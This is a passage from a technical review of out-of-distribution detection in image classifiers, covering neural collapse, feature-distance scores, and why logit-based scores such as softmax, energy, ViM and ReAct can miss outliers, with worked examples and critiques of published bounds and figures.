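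Few real outliers exactly meet the condition in the last step. A chest X-ray, for example, differs from stained tissue in shape as well as colour, and the network may respond to the shapes. Only measurements on trained networks can show how often outliers land among the ID inputs.

### Neural collapse and the class subspace

Late in training, the penultimate features tend towards a very regular arrangement called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, define it with two covariance matrices. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The within-class and between-class covariances are

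$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_c^i-\mu_c)(h_c^i-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,$$

where $h_c^i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th training image of class $c$. The first describes how images scatter around their own class mean, and the second how the class means scatter around the overall mean. With classes of equal size, they add up to the total covariance $\Sigma$. Neural collapse has four properties:

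- The variation within classes vanishes, so $\Sigma_W\to 0$.
- The class means, measured from $\mu_G$, become equally long and form equal angles with one another. The cosine of each angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes every angle is about 96 degrees. The general figure is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- Each class's weight vector $w_c$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu_G$.
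- The classifier assigns every input to the class with the nearest mean.

Full collapse requires training long after the network stops making errors on the training images. But Liu and Qin saw a tendency toward collapse by epoch 50 in a CIFAR-10 network, and they rely on that tendency rather than on full collapse.

The class subspace consists of the directions spanned by the vectors $\mu_c-\mu_G$. It has at most $C-1$ dimensions, because these vectors add up to zero when the classes are equally large. Under full collapse, all variation among the training features lies inside it. The effective rank measures how close a network is to this state by counting the directions that hold appreciable variance. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $\hat\lambda_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ are their shares of the total,

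$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

If variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, the effective rank is $k$. If one direction has 90% of the variance and another has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4. Full collapse gives $C-1$ equal eigenvalues, so the effective rank is $C-1$.

### Networks trained on one kind of image

Yang and colleagues applied these measures to networks trained on a *single domain*, where all the classes share one visual context, such as one type of microscope or satellite. A classifier of satellite images never needs the features that distinguish satellite images from other images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are more varied, so features that separate their classes also help to separate kinds of image. Yang and colleagues call the loss of sensitivity in single-domain networks Domain-Sensitivity Collapse.

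The experiments used a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights and was trained separately on each of eight datasets. Colon and Tissue contain microscope images, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Fashion contains catalogue pictures of clothing. The other four contain photographs of food, yoga poses, waste and rocks. About a third of the classes in each dataset were left out of training and used as near outliers. The far outliers came from other datasets, including images of digits, house numbers and textures, and chest X-rays.

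| Dataset | Training images | Classes in training | Effective rank | Share of variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 46,650 | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% |
| Food | 50,250 | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% |
| Fashion | 31,500 | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% |
| EuroSAT | 14,625 | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% |
| Tissue | 108,060 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% |
| Yoga | 2,307 | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% |
| Garbage | 2,310 | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% |
| Rock | 1,245 | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% |

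The feature vectors have 2,048 dimensions, but in the first five rows the effective rank is close to $C-1$, its value under full collapse. The 2% for Food almost certainly describes training images, because the network classifies only 53% of Food's test images correctly, and misclassified images would lie far from their class mean. A detector works on new images, whose features may be much less compact.

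Yang and colleagues count Yoga as a sixth severe case because its effective rank is low, meaning its features vary in few directions. However, 65% of the variance is within classes, so the features have not collapsed onto the class means.

Garbage and Rock are the controls. Images within each of their classes vary widely, and according to Yang and colleagues, the network cannot discard this variation without losing cues it needs for classification. But the controls are also much smaller than the collapsed datasets. All the networks trained for 300 epochs in batches of 256 images, so the Rock network received about 1,500 weight updates and the Colon network about 55,000. Less training could explain the weaker collapse just as well as more varied images.

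The results do not show that the controls detect far outliers better than the collapsed networks, which we would expect if collapse were the main obstacle to detection. Yang and colleagues report FPR95 in its reversed form, with outliers as the positive class. With the Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 features, this reversed FPR95 was 6% for Fashion and 52% for Food, although both networks had collapsed to a similar degree. When they fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on varied images, on the same datasets, it was below 1% for Colon and Tissue but 29% for Garbage and 60% for Rock. The effective ranks in the table are for the ResNet-50 networks, and the transformers may have a different geometry. Still, the size and difficulty of a dataset seem to matter at least as much as its effective rank.

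Yang and colleagues avoided comparing different datasets by following one pretrained network through training. As they fine-tuned it on a single domain, its effective rank fell and its reversed FPR95 tended to rise.

### The distance theorem

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem on why distance scores should fail in collapsed networks. Let $P$ project a feature vector onto the class subspace, which they define as the span of the top eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and let $P_\perp=I-P$ give the remainder. The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that features have little energy outside the subspace:

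$$\mathbb E\,\lVert P_\perp h\rVert_2^2\le\tau^2 .$$

The main text states this for ID inputs, and the proof applies it to outliers as well. The second is that the outliers' projections onto the subspace lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of those of ID inputs. The conclusion concerns the nearest-neighbour score $S$:

$$W_1\bigl(S(h_{\text{ID}}),S(h_{\text{OOD}})\bigr)\le L_k\varepsilon+4L_k\tau^2,\qquad L_k\le 1 .$$

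$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one group's scores must move to match the other group's distribution. The bound implies that if outliers resemble ID inputs inside the class subspace and neither group has a large component outside it, their nearest-neighbour scores will be almost the same. The paper derives a similar bound for scores computed from the logits.

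Scores that are close in absolute terms can still be easy to separate. Suppose that every ID feature vector equals its class mean, and that every outlier lies 0.1 away from a class mean, at right angles to the class subspace. The nearest-neighbour distance is then 0 for every ID input and 0.1 for every outlier. Any threshold between these values gives perfect separation and the AUROC is 100%, although both assumptions hold with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\tau^2=0.01$. Whether a gap of 0.1 is noticeable depends on how widely the ID scores vary, which the theorem does not take into account.

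The example also shows a mistake in the bound, which allows a difference of at most 0.04 when the true difference is 0.1. The term $4\tau^2$ is right for squared distances, but the score in the proof is an ordinary distance, which can change by an amount of order $\tau$.

For the Mahalanobis distance, Yang and colleagues argue that regularising the covariance with a constant $\lambda$ limits the contribution from outside the subspace to the order of $\tau^2/\lambda$. This is small only if $\lambda$ is much larger than $\tau^2$. With $\tau^2=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the contribution could be around 100.

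Their measurements are in tension with the theorem. They compared the average length of $P_\perp h$ for ID inputs and outliers over several class splits of each dataset. Outliers had the greater average length in 28 of 30 splits for the six datasets they class as severely collapsed, and in all 10 for Garbage and Rock. This doesn't contradict the assumption outright, since both lengths may be small. But it means the network has compressed the difference without removing it, and a score sensitive to small deviations outside the subspace could still detect it.

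The ranking of the detectors fits this explanation. Averaged over the eight datasets, the reversed FPR95 on far outliers was 26% for the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, 35% for the nearest-neighbour distance, and 53% for the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations in directions of low variance. ViM adds the length of the feature vector's component outside a principal subspace to the logits, whereas the energy score uses only the logits.

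### Changing the amount of collapse

If training causes the failure by discarding shared features, a network trained to retain them should detect outliers better. Yang and colleagues test this with Teacher-Guided Training. The teacher is a frozen DINOv2 network that produces a feature vector $u(x)$ for each training image. The method subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ of these vectors and projects out the directions in which the teacher's class means differ:

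$$u_{\text{dom}}(x)=(I-P_{\text{cls}})(u(x)-\mu).$$

The remainder describes variation within classes, such as style and texture. During training, an extra output head predicts $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$ from the student's penultimate vector, and the loss is cross-entropy plus the cosine mismatch between prediction and target. The teacher and the extra head aren't needed after training, so they add no computation to detection.

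With ResNet-50 students, the average reversed FPR95 on far outliers fell by 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis distance, from 25.55% to 13.94%. For nearest neighbours, it fell by 12.27 points in the results table, from 34.98% to 22.71%, although the abstract reports a fall of 12.87. The effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on Colon, but fell from 79 to 65 on Garbage.

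The improvement is large, but DINOv2 learned from far more varied images than the students did, so they may have acquired new features from it rather than retained ones they would have lost. Two other results support this explanation. When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, which had little to learn from such a teacher, the Mahalanobis figure improved by less than one point, from 22.3% to 21.5%. With ResNet-50, detection of withheld classes from the same domain improved by 11 points, from 70.1% to 59.1%. Restored sensitivity to the domain would not explain that gain, because withheld classes share their domain features with the training classes.

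Other interventions change how compact the classes are without using a teacher. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, an extra training loss that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. Ray used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and combined features from its second and fourth blocks. With CenterLoss, the average AUROC over house numbers, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and random noise fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

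This is weak evidence that compact classes are harmful. The comparison used one random seed, and the CenterLoss version had a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five seeds, so a difference of 1.17 points could easily be chance. Ray's detector also included a small network trained on house numbers and noise, so its training covered two of the three outlier types.

Supervised contrastive learning, which draws images of the same class together in feature space, gives a somewhat clearer result. In Yang and colleagues' single-domain tests, it raised the Mahalanobis distance's reversed FPR95 on far outliers from 26% to 32%. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that features collapsed in networks trained with normalised logits, and that adding a loss term that accounts for feature distances improved many post-hoc detectors.

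In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) found that L2 normalisation, which scales each feature vector to unit length during training, brings on neural collapse earlier and improves detection, especially for the worst of several randomly initialised networks. The paper links collapse to better detection, while cautioning that it is probably not the only mechanism, yet Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse harms detection. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) also reports tighter classes with normalisation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 test images, a standard measure of within-class spread relative to between-class spread fell from 3.8 to 3.1.

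In a later paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) show that normalisation frees the length of the feature vector from the constraints of neural collapse, so the features retain more information. The loss depends only on the direction of the normalised vector, so the directions can collapse while the original lengths continue to vary. The improvement could therefore come from more collapse in direction or from less collapse in length.

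Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, varied collapse by layer. They inserted two extra layers, the projector, between the main network (the encoder) and the classification head. The projector's weights stayed fixed in a simplex arrangement to induce collapse, while an extra loss term kept the encoder's features spread out. The networks learned 100 ImageNet classes, and the outliers came from eight other datasets. Lower values of the collapse measure mean tighter classes, and FPR95 has its usual meaning here:

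| Network | Collapse measure: encoder | Collapse measure: projector | FPR95: encoder | FPR95: projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 87.6% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 86.2% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 | 2.75 | 90.9% | 83.2% |

The more collapsed layer detected outliers better in all three networks. Making the projector trainable instead of fixed weakened the collapse in VGG17 and raised its FPR95 from 65% to 74%. These results are the most direct evidence against the view that collapse is harmful.

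These results have exceptions. A projector with one layer instead of two gave VGG17 slightly tighter classes (0.375 against 0.393) but an FPR95 of 87%. With ViT-Tiny, the full method improved detection compared with an ordinary network even though the final features had collapsed less. Harun and colleagues also used only the energy score, which needs logits, so they compared how well a classifier built on each layer reveals outliers. A distance measured in the encoder's own feature space might have given a different result. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 had FPR95s of 95% and 97%, no better than random scores.

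### Detectors that rely on collapse

Tight ID clusters could make outliers easier to notice, since even a small deviation from a compact cluster is unusual. Several detectors build on this idea. Liu and Qin's starts from two of the properties of neural collapse. If features converge to their class means and the class means align with the weight vectors, the centred features $h-\mu_G$ of training images converge to multiples of $w_c$. Nothing in training produces this alignment for outliers. The detector therefore computes, for the predicted class $c$,

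$$\frac{(h-\mu_G)^\top w_c}{\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert_2}+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is high when the centred feature vector points in the same direction as the class's weight vector. The second increases with the length of the feature vector, which helps identify outliers because they tend to lie closer to the origin, while the simplex arrangement requires ID features to lie away from it. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

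The length term matters most where the clusters are loose. It raised the average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6% on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, whose classes are less compact, but left it at 90.5% on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 network, softmax scored 89.8% and nearest neighbours 92.2%, so a score designed around collapse was not the best choice even where the clusters were tight.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, add a fifth property. As training progresses, the mean feature vector of the outliers becomes orthogonal to the mean of every known class. They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as outliers. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the first $d$ principal components of the training features:

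$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\lVert P h\rVert_2}{\lVert h\rVert_2},$$

where $P$ now projects onto those components. For vision transformers, they multiply the score by the largest logit. A theorem in the paper states that if variation within classes vanishes, the class means form a simplex and the orthogonality holds, then the score is zero at the outliers' mean and non-zero for every ID input. This does not imply that each outlier has a low score, as Ben Ammar and colleagues point out.

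NECO depends on the outliers' length outside the class subspace, which Yang and colleagues' theorem assumes to be small. The score divides the length inside the subspace by the total length, so it is usable even when the length outside is small in absolute terms. For example, an outlier with a length of 0.05 inside the subspace and 0.05 outside scores 0.71, while an ID input with 1 inside and the same 0.05 outside scores almost 1.

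On the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, NECO had a higher AUROC than softmax with both SVHN (95.9% vs. 92.1%) and CIFAR-100 (86.6% vs. 85.1%) as the outliers. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers, NECO did worse than softmax (70.3% vs. 75.4%). It also had difficulties with DeiT, a vision transformer trained by distillation.

*EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle between the feature vector and the ID subspace, which is the arccosine of the same ratio measured from a different origin. Over three ImageNet networks and four outlier sets, the angle alone averaged an AUROC of 90.9%, and combining it with the entropy of the softmax probabilities raised this to 92.7%. The position of a feature vector relative to the class subspace is thus informative on large datasets too.

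### When collapse helps and when it hurts

Whether collapse helps depends on whether it reduces the spread of ID features more than it reduces the outliers' displacement from them. Consider a single direction in which ID features have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and outliers have the same spread but a mean that differs by $\delta$. A detector that knows this direction has an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/(\sigma\sqrt2))$. With $\delta=3$ and $\sigma=1$, the AUROC is 98.3%. Suppose that training then reduces $\sigma$ to 0.1:

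| Outliers' displacement after training | $\delta/\sigma$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 76.0% |

In the first row, the network still responds to what sets the outliers apart, and the tighter ID cluster makes them stand out. In the middle row, the cluster's spread and the outliers' distance from it shrink by the same factor, like $h_2$ in the earlier two-coordinate example, so detection is unaffected in principle. In the last row, the network has learned to map the outliers almost onto the ID cluster.

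Varied training classes make the first outcome more likely. To separate frogs, ships and trucks, a network needs features that respond to many colours, textures and shapes, and an outlier will probably differ from the known classes in some of these. A network trained only to separate tissue types may respond to far fewer properties. Much of the disagreement between the papers matches this difference in training classes. Liu and Qin, Ben Ammar and colleagues, and Harun and colleagues found that collapse helped with CIFAR or ImageNet classes, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it was harmful in single-domain networks.

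Results for two detectors in these settings support the distinction. On Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 network, their detector had an average AUROC of 90.5%, compared with 69.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On far outliers in Yang and colleagues' single-domain networks, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 91.2% compared with 83.7% for Liu and Qin's detector. The second comparison used a larger ResNet and different outliers, so the variety of the training images may not be the only cause of the reversal.

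Which features work better also depends on the kind of outlier. In the single-domain tests, the Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv2 features, with no training on the known classes, had a reversed FPR95 of 1% for far outliers, compared with 26% on the trained ResNet-50's features. For withheld classes from the same domain, the frozen features did worse, with 81% compared with 70% for the trained features. A new type of tissue differs from the known types in much the same features that distinguish the known types from one another, and training on the known classes strengthens those features.

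## Why the logits can fail to show the difference

Softmax confidence, the energy score and many other detectors use the logits rather than the penultimate features. They can miss an outlier if the features don't distinguish it from in-distribution inputs, if the final linear layer doesn't respond to the difference, if softmax removes it, or if the score measures uncertainty about the label rather than about which distribution the input came from.

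No logit score can help in the first case, because the logits depend only on the penultimate vector $h$. In the other three cases, the difference is lost after the penultimate layer, so a detector that uses the features directly can avoid the loss.

### Directions the head does not respond to

Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the class weight vectors, so that the logits for features $h$ are $z=Wh+b$. The null space of $W$ consists of all vectors $v$ with $Wv=0$. Adding such a vector to $h$ leaves every logit unchanged.

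Suppose there are three features and two classes, and the two logits are the first two features. The feature vectors $(5,0,0)$ and $(5,0,20)$ both give the logits $(5,0)$ and a softmax confidence of 0.993. If the third feature stays close to zero on all training images, the second input is clearly unusual, but any score computed from the logits alone is the same for both inputs.

Real heads can have large null spaces. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 features into 10 logits, so at least 502 dimensions of the feature space have no effect on the output. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, the number is at least 1,048. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its head might have no null space, in which case the features could be recovered exactly from the logits.

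*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which researchers altered images drastically while changing their features only within the null space. The images looked like nothing in the training set, yet the network still classified them with high confidence. The earlier work also proposed NuSA, a score equal to the share of a feature vector's length that lies outside the null space. On BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K, NuSA detected Textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best score based on logits or probabilities.

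Yang and colleagues give a bound on how far logit scores can differ in collapsed networks. It keeps the assumptions of their theorem on distances: outliers lie within $\varepsilon$ of in-distribution (ID) inputs inside the class subspace, and the remainder $P_\perp h$ has a mean squared length of at most $\tau^2$. They also assume that the head hardly responds to the remainder, $\lVert WP_\perp\rVert\le\eta$, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the softmax and energy scores $S$, the bound is

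$$W_1\bigl(S(z_{\text{ID}}),S(z_{\text{OOD}})\bigr)\le \lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon+L_S\,\eta\,\tau,$$

with $L_S\le1$ for energy and $L_S\le2$ for softmax. The proof splits the difference between two logit vectors into a part from inside the class subspace and a part from outside it. The inside part has a length of at most $\lVert W\rVert\varepsilon$, and the head shrinks the outside part by the factor $\eta$. A change in the logits then changes the energy by no more than its own length. Since ID inputs and outliers can both have a remainder, the last term should be twice as large, but this does not affect the argument.

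In the three-feature example, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are both zero, so the bound is zero and the scores are identical however large the third feature becomes. When the bound is above zero, it has the same weakness as the theorem on distances: a small gap can still be enough to rank inputs correctly. But energy scores usually vary a good deal among ID images, because some photographs show their class more clearly than others, and this variation can easily hide a small gap.

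### ViM: adding back what the head drops

Wang and colleagues designed ViM (virtual-logit matching) to restore some of this information. The method first shifts the features by a constant vector so that the head needs no offset $b$. It then finds the principal subspace, the $D$ directions that account for most of the size of the shifted training features. For a new feature vector, it computes the length $r(h)$ of the residual, which is the part of the vector outside this subspace.

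The residual's length is on a different scale from the logits, so ViM multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The result acts as the logit of an additional "outlier" class, and the score is that class's softmax probability. This ranks inputs in the same way as

$$\alpha\,r(h)-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}=\alpha\,r(h)+E(x),$$

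where $E(x)$ is the energy and higher values indicate an outlier. In the example, let the principal subspace consist of the first two features and let $\alpha=5$. The table includes a third input whose logits are both higher by 2:

| Features | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.993 | −5.01 | −5.01 |
| (5, 0, 20) | (5, 0) | 0.993 | −5.01 | 94.99 |
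| (7, 2, 0) | (7, 2) | 0.993 | −7.01 | −7.01 |

ViM computes its principal subspace from the training features, not from the head's weights. The residual therefore overlaps with the null space but is not identical to it, and it can include directions that affect the logits.

Wang and colleagues compared the scores on BiT. Two of their four outlier sets were OpenImage-O, 17,632 varied photographs that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O, 2,000 images selected because they fool detectors. KL matching compares the complete vector of class probabilities with the average vector of each class. The numbers are AUROCs:

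| Score | Textures | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 57.1% | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Energy | 81.1% | 63.6% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| KL matching | 86.9% | 65.7% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Residual alone | 97.7% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 76.8% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 83.9% | 91.5% | 89.3% |

The residual works very well on Textures but poorly on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and other species. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the residual's length, which averaged 8.16 on Textures and 4.65 on iNaturalist, the lowest of the four sets. The residual also contains no information about which known class an image resembles.

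The null space cannot fully explain weak logit scores. DeiT-base, like ViT-B/16, has 768 features and 1,000 logits, yet its average AUROC over the four outlier sets was 72.8% with the energy score and 85.3% with ViM. KL matching, which uses only the probabilities, reached 83.5%. Most of the information the energy score missed in this network was therefore still in the head's output, and was lost when the score reduced the 1,000 logits to one number.

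Li and colleagues are more sceptical about combining features and logits. In their tests, ViM did not consistently outperform softmax or the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the normalised softmax and Mahalanobis scores improved the detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the scores cannot help much if both fail on the same outliers.

### What softmax removes

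Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the first and third rows of the example have the same confidence although their energies differ by 2. The overall level of the logits is useful to a detector when training images tend to produce higher logits than outliers do, which often happens because the training images have longer feature vectors. The energy score includes this level, but it cannot recover anything from the null space, as the second row shows.

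Confidence has a more serious problem on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that it can rise towards 100% there. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers, pooling and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many convex regions. Within region $l$, the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $V^l x+a^l$. The theorem requires that no matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$,

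$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\max_c\,p_c(t x)=1 .$$

The proof follows a straight line from the origin through $x$. A line cannot leave a convex region and later return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on the line stays in a single region. From there each logit changes at a constant rate. Let $v_c$ be the row for class $c$, $a_c$ its constant, and $k$ the class whose logit has the highest rate, which is unique except for rare choices of $x$. Its probability is

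$$p_k(tx)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq k}e^{-t\,(v_k-v_c)^\top x+a_c-a_k}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. Dividing the logits by a temperature slows this down without changing the limit.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on random noise, which they multiplied by a growing constant until the network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median constant was 8.1. When they then brought the pixels back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. These images are valid inputs, but they are odd, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes almost nine in ten pixel values past the maximum.

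The energy score has the same problem as softmax, since it also becomes more and more ID-like if the largest logit keeps growing along the line. Distance in feature space works better, because logit differences can grow without limit only if the features do too, and that moves the features far from those of every training image. The nearest-neighbour score would benefit only without its usual scaling of features to unit length.

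Scores that treat higher confidence or a larger logit as evidence that an input is ID cannot identify these inputs. Hein and colleagues draw this conclusion about every technique that uses the classifier's output. That is too broad, because logits far above any seen in training suggest that an input is OOD.

Ordinary outliers are much less extreme. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 80% on SVHN's house numbers, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 85.0%. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This increased the AUROC on SVHN to 98.1% but left it at about 85% on CIFAR-100, so excess confidence far from the data and confusion with similar classes are evidently separate problems.

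### ReAct: clipping large activations

Some outliers get high logits because a few penultimate units respond unusually strongly. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The units had nearly equal average activations on ID images, but on outliers their averages varied widely and some were very high.

Their repair limits each activation before the head computes the logits:

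$$\bar h_i=\min(h_i,c),\qquad \bar z=W\bar h+b .$$

The limit $c$ is a percentile of the activations on ID data, usually the 90th. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of ten units. An ID image activates each unit at 0.9, for a logit of 9, while an outlier activates only one unit, at 10, for a logit of 10. Clipping the activations at $c=1$ leaves the ID image's logit at 9 and lowers the outlier's to 1.

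Averaged over four outlier sets, clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4% and raised its AUROC from 86.2% to 93.0%. The FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on Textures. The average FPR95 depended heavily on the clipping limit. It was 44.6% with the limit at the 99th percentile and 74.6% at the 65th, which is worse than without clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a user can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original activations.

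Sun, Guo and Li also tried clipping at earlier layers and found that it worked best at the penultimate layer, where the activation patterns of ID images and outliers differed most. Clipping removes the mechanism behind Hein and colleagues' theorem. Once an activation reaches the limit, it stops growing, so the logits stop growing too and confidence levels off below 100%, though possibly only slightly.

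The benefit depends on the network and the outliers. Results from Zhang and colleagues allow a comparison with plain softmax confidence. The numbers are AUROCs:

| Training data | Near-OOD: softmax | Near-OOD: ReAct | Far-OOD: softmax | Far-OOD: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 87.1% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 81.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 93.7% |

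ReAct has a large lead only on far outliers for ImageNet-1K. An outlier that closely resembles a known class may activate the same units to the same degree, leaving ReAct no excess activation to clip. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RepVGG, another convolutional network, ReAct also reduced the energy score's average AUROC from 76.4% to 49.1%, which is no better than chance.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

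Even a classifier with perfect probabilities could be a poor outlier detector. A class probability estimates $P(y\mid x,\text{ID})$, which assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Suppose the input is a single number and two equally common classes follow $N(-2,1)$ and $N(2,1)$. At $x=0$ both classes are equally likely, so the confidence is only 50%, although values near 0 are not rare in the training data. At $x=10$ the second class is $e^{40}$ times as likely as the first, so the confidence is almost exactly 100%, but the density of the training data is about $2.5\times10^{-15}$, compared with 0.054 at $x=0$. A detector that rejects inputs with low softmax confidence would therefore reject $x=0$ and accept $x=10$.

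Li and colleagues looked for both errors in trained networks. For the first, they used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several correct labels. These photographs come from the training distribution, but they are ambiguous for a classifier that must choose one label. Five networks, from ResNet-18 to the large pretrained ViT-G/14 DINOv2, were markedly less certain on them than on other ID images. The logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of around 60%. This comparison leaves out the easy ID images, so it shows a source of errors but not how common they are overall.

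For the opposite error, they used the "striped" category of Textures. The networks' certainty was about the same on striped patterns as on ID images, and every logit score they tried performed close to chance. In a smaller experiment, they trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them had nearly the same distribution as on real trucks.

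They also measured how often such errors occur across 14 networks trained or evaluated on ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the outliers. The average FPR95 of softmax confidence was 66.5%, so thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted about two thirds of the outliers on average. The averages for the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the probabilities were all above 60%. A score with no information would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the logits help, but far too little for a user who needs to catch most outliers.

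A language test gave even worse results, but it is weaker evidence. BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset, classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as outliers, the FPR95 was 95% or slightly higher for all four scores. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have been confident because its predictions were correct. For a third dataset, QNLI, the paper reports 83% to 88% in its results table but above 92% in its text.

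Better uncertainty estimates do not necessarily solve this problem. Bayesian methods and ensembles are meant to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this is still uncertainty about labels, and that it shrinks as the training set grows, even though the number of possible outliers stays the same. When they fitted a Bayesian last layer to ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks, outlier detection became worse as they added training data.

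### When class evidence is what a detector needs

Logit scores are still competitive on many semantic shifts. The head discards most of the feature space, which helps when the discarded part contains mostly irrelevant variation. In the earlier example with 511 irrelevant coordinates, this variation lowered the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC to about 58%. A head trained to separate the classes would discard most of those coordinates.

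Using the logits helps most when an outlier is the same kind of picture as the training images but shows a new object. A bicycle photographed on the same street as the training set's cars and buses has a familiar background, lighting and image quality. It stands out because it gives only weak evidence for any known class, and the logits measure that evidence. A chest X-ray shown to a classifier of tissue images differs mostly in ways unrelated to the classes, so a distance between features is the better choice.

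A 2025 study of logit scores and the single-domain experiments fit this account. The first two rows of AUROCs come from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the last two from Yang and colleagues:

| Known classes | Outliers | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 88.0% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
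| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.9% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Eight single domains | Withheld classes, same domain | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Eight single domains | Other domains | 81.0% | 81.7% | 91.2% |

The logit scores are ahead or level when the outliers are new classes in similar pictures, and behind when the pictures themselves look different. Some of the CIFAR-10 figures probably come from the same measurements as the benchmark results above. Liang and colleagues describe their network as a ResNet-50, but their softmax and ReAct averages match Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 averages to the second decimal.

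Liang and colleagues go further and propose a new logit score. They observed that ID images tend to have a higher largest logit than outliers and lower values for the remaining classes. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits so that $z_{(1)}$ is the largest and computes

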